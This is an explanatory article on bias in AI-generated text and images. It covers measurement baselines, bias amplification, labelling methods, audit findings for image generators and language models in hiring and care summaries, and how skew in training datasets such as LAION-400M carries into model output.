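# Bias in AI-generated content: how skewed training data, content restrictions and human reviewers shape it

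## What is biased generated content, and against what is it measured?

Bias in AI-generated content is a systematic skew in how the text and pictures that AI models produce portray groups of people. One picture of a male lawyer doesn't show such a skew, but a thousand pictures of lawyers, nearly all of them men, might if the share of men differs from what one had reason to expect. Much of the dispute in this field is about what share to expect. The skew can come from the training data, the training itself, the restrictions developers place on output, or the people who check the output before it takes effect. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, count as bias any systematic pattern that reflects, reproduces or amplifies stereotypes and imbalances of power, even if nobody intended it and the design has no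 flaw.

### How models produce text and pictures

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, uses the text so far to compute a probability for each word that could come next (strictly, each token, which may be only a piece of a word). The software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. For example, if the model gives "her" a probability of 60% and "his" 15% after "The nurse picked up" (invented figures), most continuations will be about a woman. These probabilities come from the training text, where "nurse" co-occurred with (appeared near) "her" more often than with "his", not from a rule that someone wrote about nurses.

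Most image generators use diffusion, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes as the dominant approach. During training, a program adds random noise to real pictures, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, while the prompt (the user's written request) steers the result toward the look of training pictures with similar captions. Different starting noise produces a different picture, so researchers can submit one prompt a hundred times and count who appears.

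The prompt "a photo of a lawyer" doesn't specify gender, age or skin colour, but a photograph has to show them, so the model generates them based on its training. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, call such prompts underspecified. Researchers use them deliberately, because if the prompt specified a trait such as gender, the images couldn't reveal the model's own tendency for that trait.

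Developers build both kinds of model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns the patterns of a very large dataset, usually with little curation. The early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, learned from 2.3 billion pairs of pictures and English captions that a program had scraped off the web. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, using example answers, preference judgements or tasks that a computer can check. Adjusting a model toward the outputs that human or automated judges prefer is called preference tuning.

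### Four kinds of bias

Generated content may leave out a group. *Going PLACES* (2026), for which people in the Global South probed image models for failures, gives examples of region-specific objects rendered as their nearest Western equivalent. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that a claim of erasure must describe a better output that includes what is missing, and explain what the output ought to have covered. For example, a meeting summary that drops one employee's contribution may erase that employee, but leaving out people's nationalities erases nothing if the source never gave them.

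A group may also appear, but tied to a role or trait: women as nurses, men as doctors. In text, one can measure the tie for any word w by comparing how probable it is near words for group A and near words for group B, as in a score that Yang and colleagues give:

bias(w) = log [ P(w | A) / P(w | B) ]

A score of zero means no difference. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) counts flattering generalisations as stereotypes too, because they also present the members of a group as alike and as different from everyone else. One output can show more than one kind of bias. In *Going PLACES*, a participant from Karnataka, in southern India, asked for a "bride in Indian marriage" and got only North Indian ceremonies, which ties Indian brides to one region's customs and leaves out the rest of the country.

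Then there is output that is simply worse for some people. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that model behaviour varies with language, dialect and even the cultural background of a name. Yang and colleagues write the fair case as an equation. Let S score the quality of a response, and let X_A and X_B be prompts concerning groups A and B. The model f is fair by this measure if

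average of S(f(X_A)) = average of S(f(X_B)).

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a database of more than 1,700 risks, categorizes unequal performance separately from misrepresentation and from toxic content. This separation makes sense because a model could depict every group in perfect proportion and still answer speakers of one dialect poorly.

Finally, content may demean a group through slurs, dehumanising comparisons or milder disparagement. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, separate such harms, which can be identified case by case, from skewed associations, which show up only in the aggregate. A tester with a definition and examples can therefore identify demeaning content in a single output, but needs many outputs and something to compare them with to find skewed roles. Corvi and colleagues also distinguish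 what a system produces from its effect on people's standing. This distinction applies to all four kinds of content, and it means that a count of pictures measures only what the system produces.

### Three baselines

Bias in generated content is measured against a baseline, commonly the model's training data, real-world statistics such as workforce or census figures, or equal shares for every group. The result can depend heavily on which baseline is used. Suppose a hypothetical model draws 80% of lawyers as men. It overrepresents men compared with equal shares, but not compared with training data in which 80% of lawyers are men.

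| Baseline | Men among lawyers (invented) | Output of 80% compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 65% | 15 points too many men |
| Workforce | 55% | 25 points too many men |
| Equal shares | 50% | 30 points too many men |

All the comparisons show too many men, though the gap doubles from the first to the last. If the developer retrains the model and the share of men falls to 60%, the direction of the bias depends on the benchmark. The output then has 5 percentage points too few men compared with the training data, but 5 too many compared with the workforce and 10 too many compared with equal shares.

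People use different yardsticks because they have different questions. Comparing output with training data isolates the model's own effect, which matters to whoever has to fix the model. Comparing it with workforce figures helps show whether viewers would get a false idea of who practises law. Comparing it with equal shares tests whether groups are equally visible, regardless of their actual shares. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) applied the last two comparisons to the same images. Their stereotype score measures distance from 50%, and their workforce gap measures distance from US workforce statistics. By the figures they cite, 87% of registered nurses are women, so a model that matched that share exactly would have a workforce gap of zero but a stereotype score of 37 out of a possible 50.

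Someone has to choose which real-world statistics to use, even though they seem the firmest of the three standards. Gupta and Brown's prompt "cleaner" could mean a janitor, an occupation that is about 29% female in the United States, or a housekeeping cleaner, about 89% female. They used a weighted average of 46% and warned readers to treat it with caution. Their models produced women in 8 to 20% of the pictures, so women are underrepresented under either reading, but the gap ranges from about 9 to about 81 percentage points.

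Geography raises the same difficulty. Mucher and colleagues compared the racial mix of generated people with US census data using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the invented lawyer example, the shares differ from the workforce by 25 points each, so the distance is 0.25. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census, at 0.452, compared with about 0.31 for the other two models. But it generated many Asian faces, so the same output would be closer to the racial mix of the world population. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) uses the world population as its benchmark, which means that only about 11% of faces should be White.

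Sometimes no statistics exist, so researchers use an educated guess as the baseline, and their findings are only as reliable as that guess. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) assumes that half of men wear a moustache and calculates that 25.5% of pictures of Mexican people should include one. For scenes from past centuries, *Synthetic History* (2025) takes its expected shares from another AI model, GPT-4o, after partly checking them against historical data.

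Even perfectly accurate statistics would not settle what a model should draw. Engelmann and Susser recall an early study of image search in which "doctor" returned mostly men and "nurse" mostly women. The results were roughly accurate for the United States, but arguably still reinforced the idea that women belong in the lower-status job. Mucher and colleagues ask whether a model should reproduce the fact that 5% of US lawyers are Black or show something more equal. Engelmann and Susser grant that pictures that depart from the facts make a system somewhat less reliable and less trusted. They conclude that the public has to debate the question, because no metric can settle it. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) makes the target a setting, with equal shares as one of several options.

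### Bias amplification

Bias amplification is narrower than bias. It is the favoured group's share of the output minus its share of the training data. In the invented case, it is 80 − 65 = 15 percentage points, so the model portrays the profession as more male than its training data did. After the retraining, it is 60 − 65 = −5 points, which means the output is less male than the data.

Averaging over many occupations takes a little more care, because some lean male and others female. Seshadri and colleagues use

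A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. They illustrate the idea with engineers who are 25% female in the training images and 10% female in the output, which gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. The formula has a blind spot. If women went from 40% in the data to 60% in the output, A would be zero although the majority had changed sides, so Seshadri and colleagues leave such occupations out.

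The share of women in the training data depends on which images one counts. Women make up 40% of the engineers in images whose captions mention gender, but 10% in images whose captions do not. A prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" resembles the second kind of caption, and the model does not amplify bias relative to those images.

The literature uses the term "amplification" loosely. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) and *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which covers automated scoring of students' work, compare the model with its dataset. But Gupta and Brown call the difference from workforce figures an "amplification gap", and *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "amplification" when an effect is stronger in the model than in the real world. The retrained lawyer model, with 60% men, would show amplification when compared with the workforce and the opposite when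 compared with its training data.

It is also hard to choose training data that will produce a desired rate in the output. Biderman and colleagues list this as an open problem and say that a developer who wants women to appear at their workforce rate cannot simply set the training data to that rate.

### Where developers restrict output, and where people judge it

A content restriction is any measure that limits or steers what a model produces, and developers can apply one at several points. Before pretraining, they can filter out data they consider harmful. In post-training, they can tune the model to decline certain requests or prefer certain answers. Once the system is in use, they can add a hidden instruction to the user's request. OpenAI did this with its image generator DALL-E 2, which had drawn mostly white men for prompts like "CEO". Biderman and colleagues recount that OpenAI secretly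 added words such as "Black" or "female" to prompts, which varied the pictures but left the model's underlying skew in place. Developers can also install a guardrail, a separate classifier that checks prompts or outputs and can block them.

Any of these can create bias as well as reduce it. Liu and colleagues cite work on lists of forbidden words (blocklists), which can exclude discussion of race along with racist abuse. Filters and refusals may also treat requests about different groups differently.

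People judge a model's output at two stages. During training, annotators compare or rate its answers, and preference tuning trains the model on their verdicts. Biderman and colleagues note that preference tuning can reduce bias or introduce new bias, depending on who the annotators are. Engelmann and Susser argue that recruiting a more varied group helps less than one might hope, because the usual procedure combines divergent judgements into a single numerical target. Once the model is in use, a reviewer such as an editor or a recruiter decides whether to accept, change or act on its output.

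### How researchers label people who do not exist

Counting men, women or racial groups in generated pictures requires labels. Because a generated person has no actual identity, a label can only record how the figure looks to a person or a program. For *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), researchers sorted 15,000 images by hand and seldom hesitated, since the models drew men and women with strongly marked sex characteristics. Larger studies automate the labeling. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used one program to find each person and crop the picture around them, so that a kitchen or garage in the background would not affect the result. A second program labeled each crop female, male or unclear. This left 2,293,295 usable images out of about 3.2 million.

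The labelling program may be biased too. *Strike a POSE* (2026) states that it measures gender as a model perceives it. Race labels are less reliable. Mucher and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classify faces and checked 300 of them against two human raters, using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters always agree. Kappa was 0.786 between the two humans and averaged 0.715 between the humans and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, kappa among all the raters fell to 0.463, and Gemini tended to apply the Hispanic label to people whom the humans labelled White. An audit that uses such labels will undercount White faces.

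Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that perceived gender can validly measure some disparities between women and men, because discrimination against women often depends on how they are perceived. A street harasser, for example, does not ask how someone identifies. Perceived gender cannot capture the harms to transgender and non-binary people, and classifying everyone as either a woman or a man adds to those harms.

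Filtering further limits what an audit can measure. Seshadri and colleagues kept only images whose gender the classifier predicted with at least 90% confidence, and Girrbach and colleagues dropped those in which nobody's gender was clear. Both choices make the male and female counts more reliable but remove androgynous figures, so neither study could measure whether a model draws such people too rarely. Racial categories can cause the same problem. Mucher and colleagues put Native American and Pacific Islander people under "other", so an audit cannot detect the absence of either group.

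## How biased is the content that current systems generate?

Most image generators that researchers audited in 2025 and 2026 draw people in heavily skewed ways. Text models vary more, and in hiring tests many favour women or Black applicants.

### Who appears in generated pictures

*T2IBias* (Sufian, Distante and colleagues, 2025) tested five openly available image models with prompts such as "A photo of a doctor" for ten professions. Each model produced 100 pictures per profession, 5,000 in all. Nine annotators of varied ethnic backgrounds labelled the apparent race and gender of every figure, and the majority label counted.

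Nearly all the nurses and caregivers drawn by each model were women. Women made up 3% of the chief executives from FLUX.1-dev and none of those from Kandinsky 3.0 and Qwen-Image. Race varied more between models. FLUX.1-dev drew only White chief executives. Kandinsky also drew mostly White people, but 75% of its caregivers were Black. Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba, drew East Asian people in at least 95% of the pictures for nine professions, and White people in 98% of the pictures of politicians.

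Sufian and colleagues conclude that the models amplify society's skew, but they did not compare the pictures with workforce statistics or training data. The US figures that Gupta and Brown cite support the conclusion more in some jobs than in others. Women hold 31% of chief executive posts, so a model that shows no women in that role understates their share by 31 percentage points. Women make up 87% of registered nurses, so a set of pictures showing only female nurses overstates their share by only 13 points.

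Averages over many jobs can hide such extremes. *BAFIS* (2026), which covers English and German job prompts, reports almost equal numbers of men and women from FLUX.1-dev. Sufian and colleagues found that the same model produced only female nurses and 97% male chief executives. Both results can be true because opposite skews in different jobs cancel out in the total.

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked two commercial systems for a photorealistic person without specifying a profession. Each system received each of four phrasings 400 times, for a total of 3,200 pictures, and a program labelled the faces. The table gives the share of men.

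| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Women make up 61.5% of the people when the two systems are pooled, a moderate figure that is not representative of either system. The systems hardly differed on race. The program classified about 96% of Gemini's people and 97% of GPT's as White, compared with 11% in the world-population baseline, and it found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures.

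The newest audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, October 2026), measures how attractive each group looks in generated images rather than how often it appears. It covered 27 image generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Most prompts named a racial or national group, a sex and a job (such as a Nigerian female lawyer), and none mentioned looks. Programs trained on human ratings then scored the attractiveness of 51,300 generated faces and 89,435 photographs of real people.

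On average, faces generated as White scored highest, and those generated as Black, Ethiopian or Nigerian scored lowest. The two main scoring programs rated White faces above Nigerian ones for all 27 systems. To test whether the programs themselves were biased toward White faces, Alvero and colleagues also ran them on the real photographs. On the primary program, the gap between White and Black people was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs, compared with 0.61 among generated faces. The program's bias therefore accounts for only part of the gap among generated faces.

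Generated faces may also change how people judge real ones. In a hiring simulation with 570 US adults, Alvero and colleagues showed one group job candidates with AI-generated faces and another group candidates with real faces. Both groups also assessed the same twelve real candidates. The group that had seen AI faces advanced 72.5% of those twelve to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the other group. The study used AI faces that earlier raters had found especially attractive, so ordinary AI faces might have a smaller effect.

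*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) reports that video clips from OpenAI's Sora mirrored real racial and gender disparities across 17 occupations and 7 awards. The clips are therefore skewed mainly when compared with equal shares for each group.

### Are newer image models less biased?

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They asked each model for 100 random objects, three pictures apiece. Their notion of bias is broad and isn't limited to people. It has three measures, one of which is hallucination, the mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in the picture:

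H = 1 − (objects in both) / (objects in either)

If the prompt names an apple and a table, and the picture also contains a tree and a basket, H is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. H averaged about 0.55 across the models.

Distribution bias, D, concerns the objects nobody asked for. Vice and colleagues count how often each one turns up across a model's 300 pictures, rescale the counts to run from 0 to 1, and compute the area under the resulting curve. A low D means that a few objects keep recurring, so despite the name a higher number is better. The miss rate, M, is the share of pictures that an image classifier fails to recognise as the thing requested. One score combines all this, and lower values mean less bias:

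B = −[ln D + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)]

Foundation (general-purpose) models averaged −1.60, compared with −1.16 for models tuned to an art style and −1.15 for anime models. The foundation models improved over the period, while the art and anime models got worse. Stable Diffusion, for example, improved from −1.64 in version 1.4 to −1.69 in version 2.1 and −1.77 in version 3.5 Large. Some of the bad scores reflect what the makers intended, since a model tuned on one cartoon character may draw that character whatever the prompt.

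None of this measures how a model portrays people. A model can stop adding trees to pictures of apples and still draw every chief executive as a man. Gupta and Brown tested this with 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, generated by four versions of Stable Diffusion, and found no steady improvement.

| Stable Diffusion version | Men in the pictures | Average distance from equal shares | Average shortfall of women against the US workforce |
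|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points |

Version 3 Medium comes about 7 points closer to the workforce than version 1.5, but no closer to equal shares. This is partly because it drew mostly women in seven of the ten jobs where women are historically the majority, compared with two to four in the earlier versions. That matches the workforce better but is not necessarily closer to an even split. Version 3 Medium was plainly worse in at least one job, with men making up 98% of its pilots, up from 80 to 88% in earlier versions. Version XL, the most skewed in the table, also did worse than versions 1.4 and 2.1 on the combined score of Vice and colleagues, at −1.45.

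Alvero and colleagues found that the trend can reverse depending on whether programs or people rate the faces. The margin by which Midjourney's faces outscored real photographs in attractiveness shrank from 0.88 standard deviations in v6 to 0.36 in v8 when programs rated them, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale when people did. The programs were trained on photographs of real people and may miss whatever makes the latest synthetic faces appealing. Human ratings are better evidence of how attractive people find a face, and they show no general decline.

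### Personas, résumés and care records

Text models also generate people when asked for a character or a sample user. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected over 1.5 million invented workers in 41 occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. The prompt specified a worker in the United States, so US labour statistics are a natural baseline. Compared with that baseline, White workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

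To see whether the models also exaggerated stereotypes, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a line relating each group's share of a job in the output to its real share. If the line is too low or too high, the group is too rare or too common across jobs in general. If it is too steep, jobs that already lean toward a group lean further in the output. The researchers found both patterns. Almost all the generated housekeepers, for instance, were Hispanic. Labelling may explain part of the underrepresentation of White people, because the US statistics can count one person in several categories and the models rarely assigned more than one.

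For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés in June 2024 for people with male or female names in 54 occupations. They matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the résumés with female names described people who were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience than those with male names. US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, but the comparison is coarse because the census does not break age down by both gender and occupation.

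The researchers then asked ChatGPT to score each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and the increase with age was larger for men, so older men scored highest. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. Because the direction of the gender gap depends on the applicant's age, a single figure for "bias against women" would not show this pattern.

A biased summary of a real person's needs might harm that person directly. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) of the London School of Economics started with social workers' notes on 617 older people in one London local authority. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to rewrite each note with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and discarded pairs that differed in sentence count or sentence length. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings,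 producing 29,616 summaries. The test compares summaries of the two versions of each note, so it needs no outside statistics as a baseline.

Summaries by Gemma, a Google model released in 2024, differed significantly between men and women, while Llama 3's did not. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and that the woman had "subsequent health complications".

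Rickman found that the models invented only 18 diagnoses across all the summaries, so the gap comes mainly from Gemma leaving out women's conditions. Local authorities allocate care by need, so a vaguer summary could lead to less care. Rickman did not test whether care workers decide differently after reading such summaries, and the notes were only 200 to 500 words long.

### When models favour women or minority candidates

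Several hiring audits suggest the opposite. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted a method that economists use on human employers. They built pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, which was typical of either Black or White Americans, and asked 14 language models whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for real entry-level job postings.

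GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave positive answers for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with large US employers. Of 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

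Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations. But their panel includes only one older model, so the finding that recent models lean toward Black and female names is much better supported than the claim about a trend. One recent model, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either race or gender.

Other researchers have found the same preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured female candidates. Women are also overrepresented in the fiction that models write. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) covers stories by ten models about people in 106 occupations. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, while at least 80% were men in only 5. Image models given similar occupations mostly draw men, so a finding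 about gender in one medium does not carry over to the other.

Even within hiring, the direction of gender bias changes with the task. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, and rated her as more qualified. But they also recommended paying her less, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar they would pay the man, so an audit of only hiring or only pay would have missed one of the two biases. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* suggests that gendered language in the job advertisement may also matter.

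Wording strongly affects images, as Balestri's "someone" shows. In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen trace this to the associations of individual words. Image models convert each word of a prompt into a list of numbers. With the converter that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses, the numbers for "pink" are close to those for pictures of women, and the numbers for "hat" are close to those for pictures of men. A prompt for an assistant in a pink hat combines these associations with that of "assistant".

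Li and colleagues added clothes and objects to job prompts and measured the gender skew on a scale where 0 means no skew. The skew fell from 0.97 to 0.63 for nurses and rose from 0.26 to 0.35 for assistants. The average across all jobs stayed at 0.69, so the extra words changed the skew for individual jobs without reducing it overall. Gupta and Brown found that newer versions of Stable Diffusion are more sensitive to phrasing. Across five gender-neutral phrasings of the same job, the share of men typically varied by 9.6 points (one standard deviation) in version 1.5 and by 13.3 points in 3 Medium. Auditors who use only one prompt per job can therefore mistake an effect of the wording for a general property of the model.

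### Copying or amplification

Few of these audits can show where a skew comes from, because auditors rarely see the training data. In Balestri's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew 94% of people as women. If women also made up 94% of the people in comparable training pictures, the model reproduced the skew in its data, but if they made up 60%, the model added 34 percentage points. The 3,200 pictures would look the same in either case. Sufian and colleagues attribute the skews they found largely to imbalanced training data, which is plausible, but they did not examine any of that data.

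Alvero and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell why results differ between successive releases, because developers change the data, preference tuning, filtering and design all at once. Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training turned the preference for White names into one for Black names. Testing that would require copies of one model saved at successive stages of training. Such copies exist for the openly released OLMo 3, whose gender skew shifts between stages. Audits of output also miss refusals, which may be more common for some groups than for others. Gao and colleagues, for example, excluded any response that contained neither "yes" nor "no".

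Guilbeault and colleagues came closer than most researchers to measuring the source of the bias. Besides the résumés, they analysed nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and found that women look younger than men in those too. Female celebrities were 6.5 years younger than male ones on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. They describe ChatGPT as amplifying this bias, yet the gap in its résumés was only 1.6 years. The smaller gap doesn't show that the model reduced the bias, because photographs of film stars are a poor guide to the text from which GPT-4o mini learned to write résumés. The résumé gap is larger than census data would suggest, but it is unknown whether it is larger than the gap in the training data.

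## How much of the skew in training data reaches the output?

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data private, but some other developers publish theirs. LAION-400M lists about 400 million web pictures with their captions, and a larger dataset from the same project was used to train Stable Diffusion. Dolma, which contains about three trillion tokens of text, was used to train the language model OLMo. For these models, researchers can compare how often different groups of people appear in the training data and in the output.

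### Who appears in LAION-400M

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled people throughout the dataset. LAION-400M is a list of links to pictures, and some of the links had stopped working, so the team used the 376 million pictures it could still download in September 2022. A detection program drew about 277 million boxes around people. After dropping boxes too small to show a person's gender, the team had 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.

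Because 200 million people were too many to label by hand, three AI models labelled the gender of people in a sample of 3 million boxes, and the team trained a classifier on 100,000 boxes where the models agreed. The classifier then labelled everyone else. A similar procedure produced race labels in seven categories. Two people labelled 648 of the pictures to check the results. On race, agreement (kappa) averaged 0.638 between the humans and the classifier and 0.654 between the two humans, so the classifier agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other.

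Men account for about 42% of the boxes and women for 35%. The rest show people of unclear gender or several people at once. White people account for about 28%, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The classifier found no clear sign of race in more than half of the boxes, so White people make up well over half of those it could label.

The team then collected every picture whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words, and compared each group's share of those pictures with its share of the whole dataset.

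| Group | Change in share when the caption contains a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes, so an increase of 206% means that a group with 2% of the pictures overall would have about 6% of the pictures with crime words. The exact size of that increase is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed about who looked Middle Eastern rather than White, Latino or South Asian. A caption with a crime word may also describe a victim, a police officer or an actor, but a model trained on these pairs can't reliably tell them apart and learns to associate the word with the face.

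The tone of the captions follows the same pattern. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The share for Middle Eastern people was 40%, the highest of any racial group. Girrbach and colleagues also found that the topics most strongly tied to each group included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, and pregnancy and flowers for White women. White people appear with everyday topics that could apply to anyone, which the team takes as a sign that they are the default in the dataset.

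### From the data to the model

To find out how far such associations carry over, Girrbach and colleagues needed to measure the training data and the output in the same way. They started with lists of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the captions that contain it, kept those whose pictures show only men or only women, and calculated the share of women. They excluded words with fewer than 100 captions, which left 2,261 words from one list and 356 from another.

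To test the models, they gave two early versions of Stable Diffusion prompts such as "a picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable pictures per word. This produced 742,000 pictures, and they again calculated the share of women for each word. They also tested 12 versions of CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting description end up close together. CLIP doesn't generate pictures, so they measured whether a word such as "sailor" was closer to pictures of men or of women.

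Words associated with women in the data were mostly associated with women in the models too. A straight line relating the associations in the data to those in the model had an R² of 0.64 for one version of Stable Diffusion and 0.63 for the other. For CLIP, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which pictures of men and women the team used as probes.

R² measures how much better the line predicts each word's share of women in the output, using the share in the data, than guessing the average for every word. An R² of 0.64 means that the line's predictions have 64% less total squared error than guessing the average. It doesn't mean that the data cause 64% of the skew for any particular word.

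R² also doesn't measure amplification. In an invented example, women make up 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% of five occupations in the data, and 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% in the output. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 1, even though the model has doubled each occupation's distance from 50%.

Some of the unexplained 36% is probably labelling error rather than the model's own contribution. Some may arise because the two Stable Diffusion versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger dataset than the one analysed, though the team expected it to have a similar mix of content. A word can also gain a gender association indirectly, by often appearing beside another word that leans male or female. Fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so the shape of the relationship explains little of the gap. The result is also a correlation,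 and a firmer test would change the data, retrain the model and see whether the output changes accordingly.

For race, the same comparison was inconclusive because the words appeared too rarely with people who are not White. At the dataset's overall rates, a word found in 100 captions would appear with about seven pictures of Black people and fewer of any other non-White group, which is too few to establish which racial group the word is more associated with. Girrbach and colleagues suggest studying race with rebalanced data. For now, the figure of 60 to 70% applies only to gender.

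### The bias amplification paradox

Image models seem to exaggerate the skew in their training data, even though training rewards them for matching that data. Seshadri and colleagues call this the bias amplification paradox. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.4's output with its training pictures for 62 occupations, generating 500 pictures per occupation with each of four neutral prompts. On average, the output was 12.57 points further from an even split than the training pictures, which looks like substantial amplification.

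Much of that comes from the mismatch already described for engineers, between captions that mention gender and prompts that do not. On average, 59.5% of the captions mentioned the person's gender, more often when it was unexpected. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for men.

This can create amplification where there was none. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of women and 800 of men, with captions that mention gender at the rates just given.

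| Captions | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Gender stated | 136 | 240 | 36% |
| Gender not stated | 64 | 560 | 10% |

The prompt "a photo of a mechanic" doesn't state gender, so the model has learned what to draw mainly from captions in the bottom row. If it copies that row exactly, 10% of its mechanics will be women. That is 40 points from an even split, while the full set of 1,000 pictures is 30 points from one, so the model seems to amplify bias by 10 points even though it has only matched the bottom row.

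Training captions and prompts differ in more than gender. Captions with the word "president" include the heads of companies, charities and cricket boards, but the model generates heads of state, often American ones, when the prompt doesn't specify a kind of president. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also compared the output with only the 500 captions per occupation that were most similar to the prompt.

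| Training captions used in the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only those that do not state gender | 8.66 points |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Most similar, and gender not stated | 4.35 points |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears. The remainder depends heavily on the prompt's wording. It is 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" someone in the occupation, but 8.72 for "a portrait photo of" the same person. When the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That test is partly too easy, since many of the captions say "woman" or "man" and the model nearly always generates the gender stated. With only the captions that leave gender out, amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures are small but differ significantly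 from zero. One possible source is the part of Stable Diffusion that processes the prompt, a version of CLIP whose own training data OpenAI has not released.

A person who types "engineer" still gets one woman in ten images, but the skew was already in the training data, among images with captions like the prompts users write. A developer who added thousands of pictures captioned "female mechanic" would therefore raise the overall share of women in the data but might barely change what the neutral prompt "mechanic" produces.

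The comparison by Girrbach and colleagues has the same mismatch between captions and prompts, since it counted all captions, including those that stated gender. The mismatch matters less there because, if it moves every word by a similar amount, the words keep their order and R² stays the same.

In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained image models without captions or prompts. They trained one set of models on more than 200,000 celebrity portraits and another on fashion photographs, with both datasets labelled for traits such as hair colour or garment texture. Each model then generated 10,000 pictures. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers ran the same classifier on the generated pictures and on real ones held back from training.

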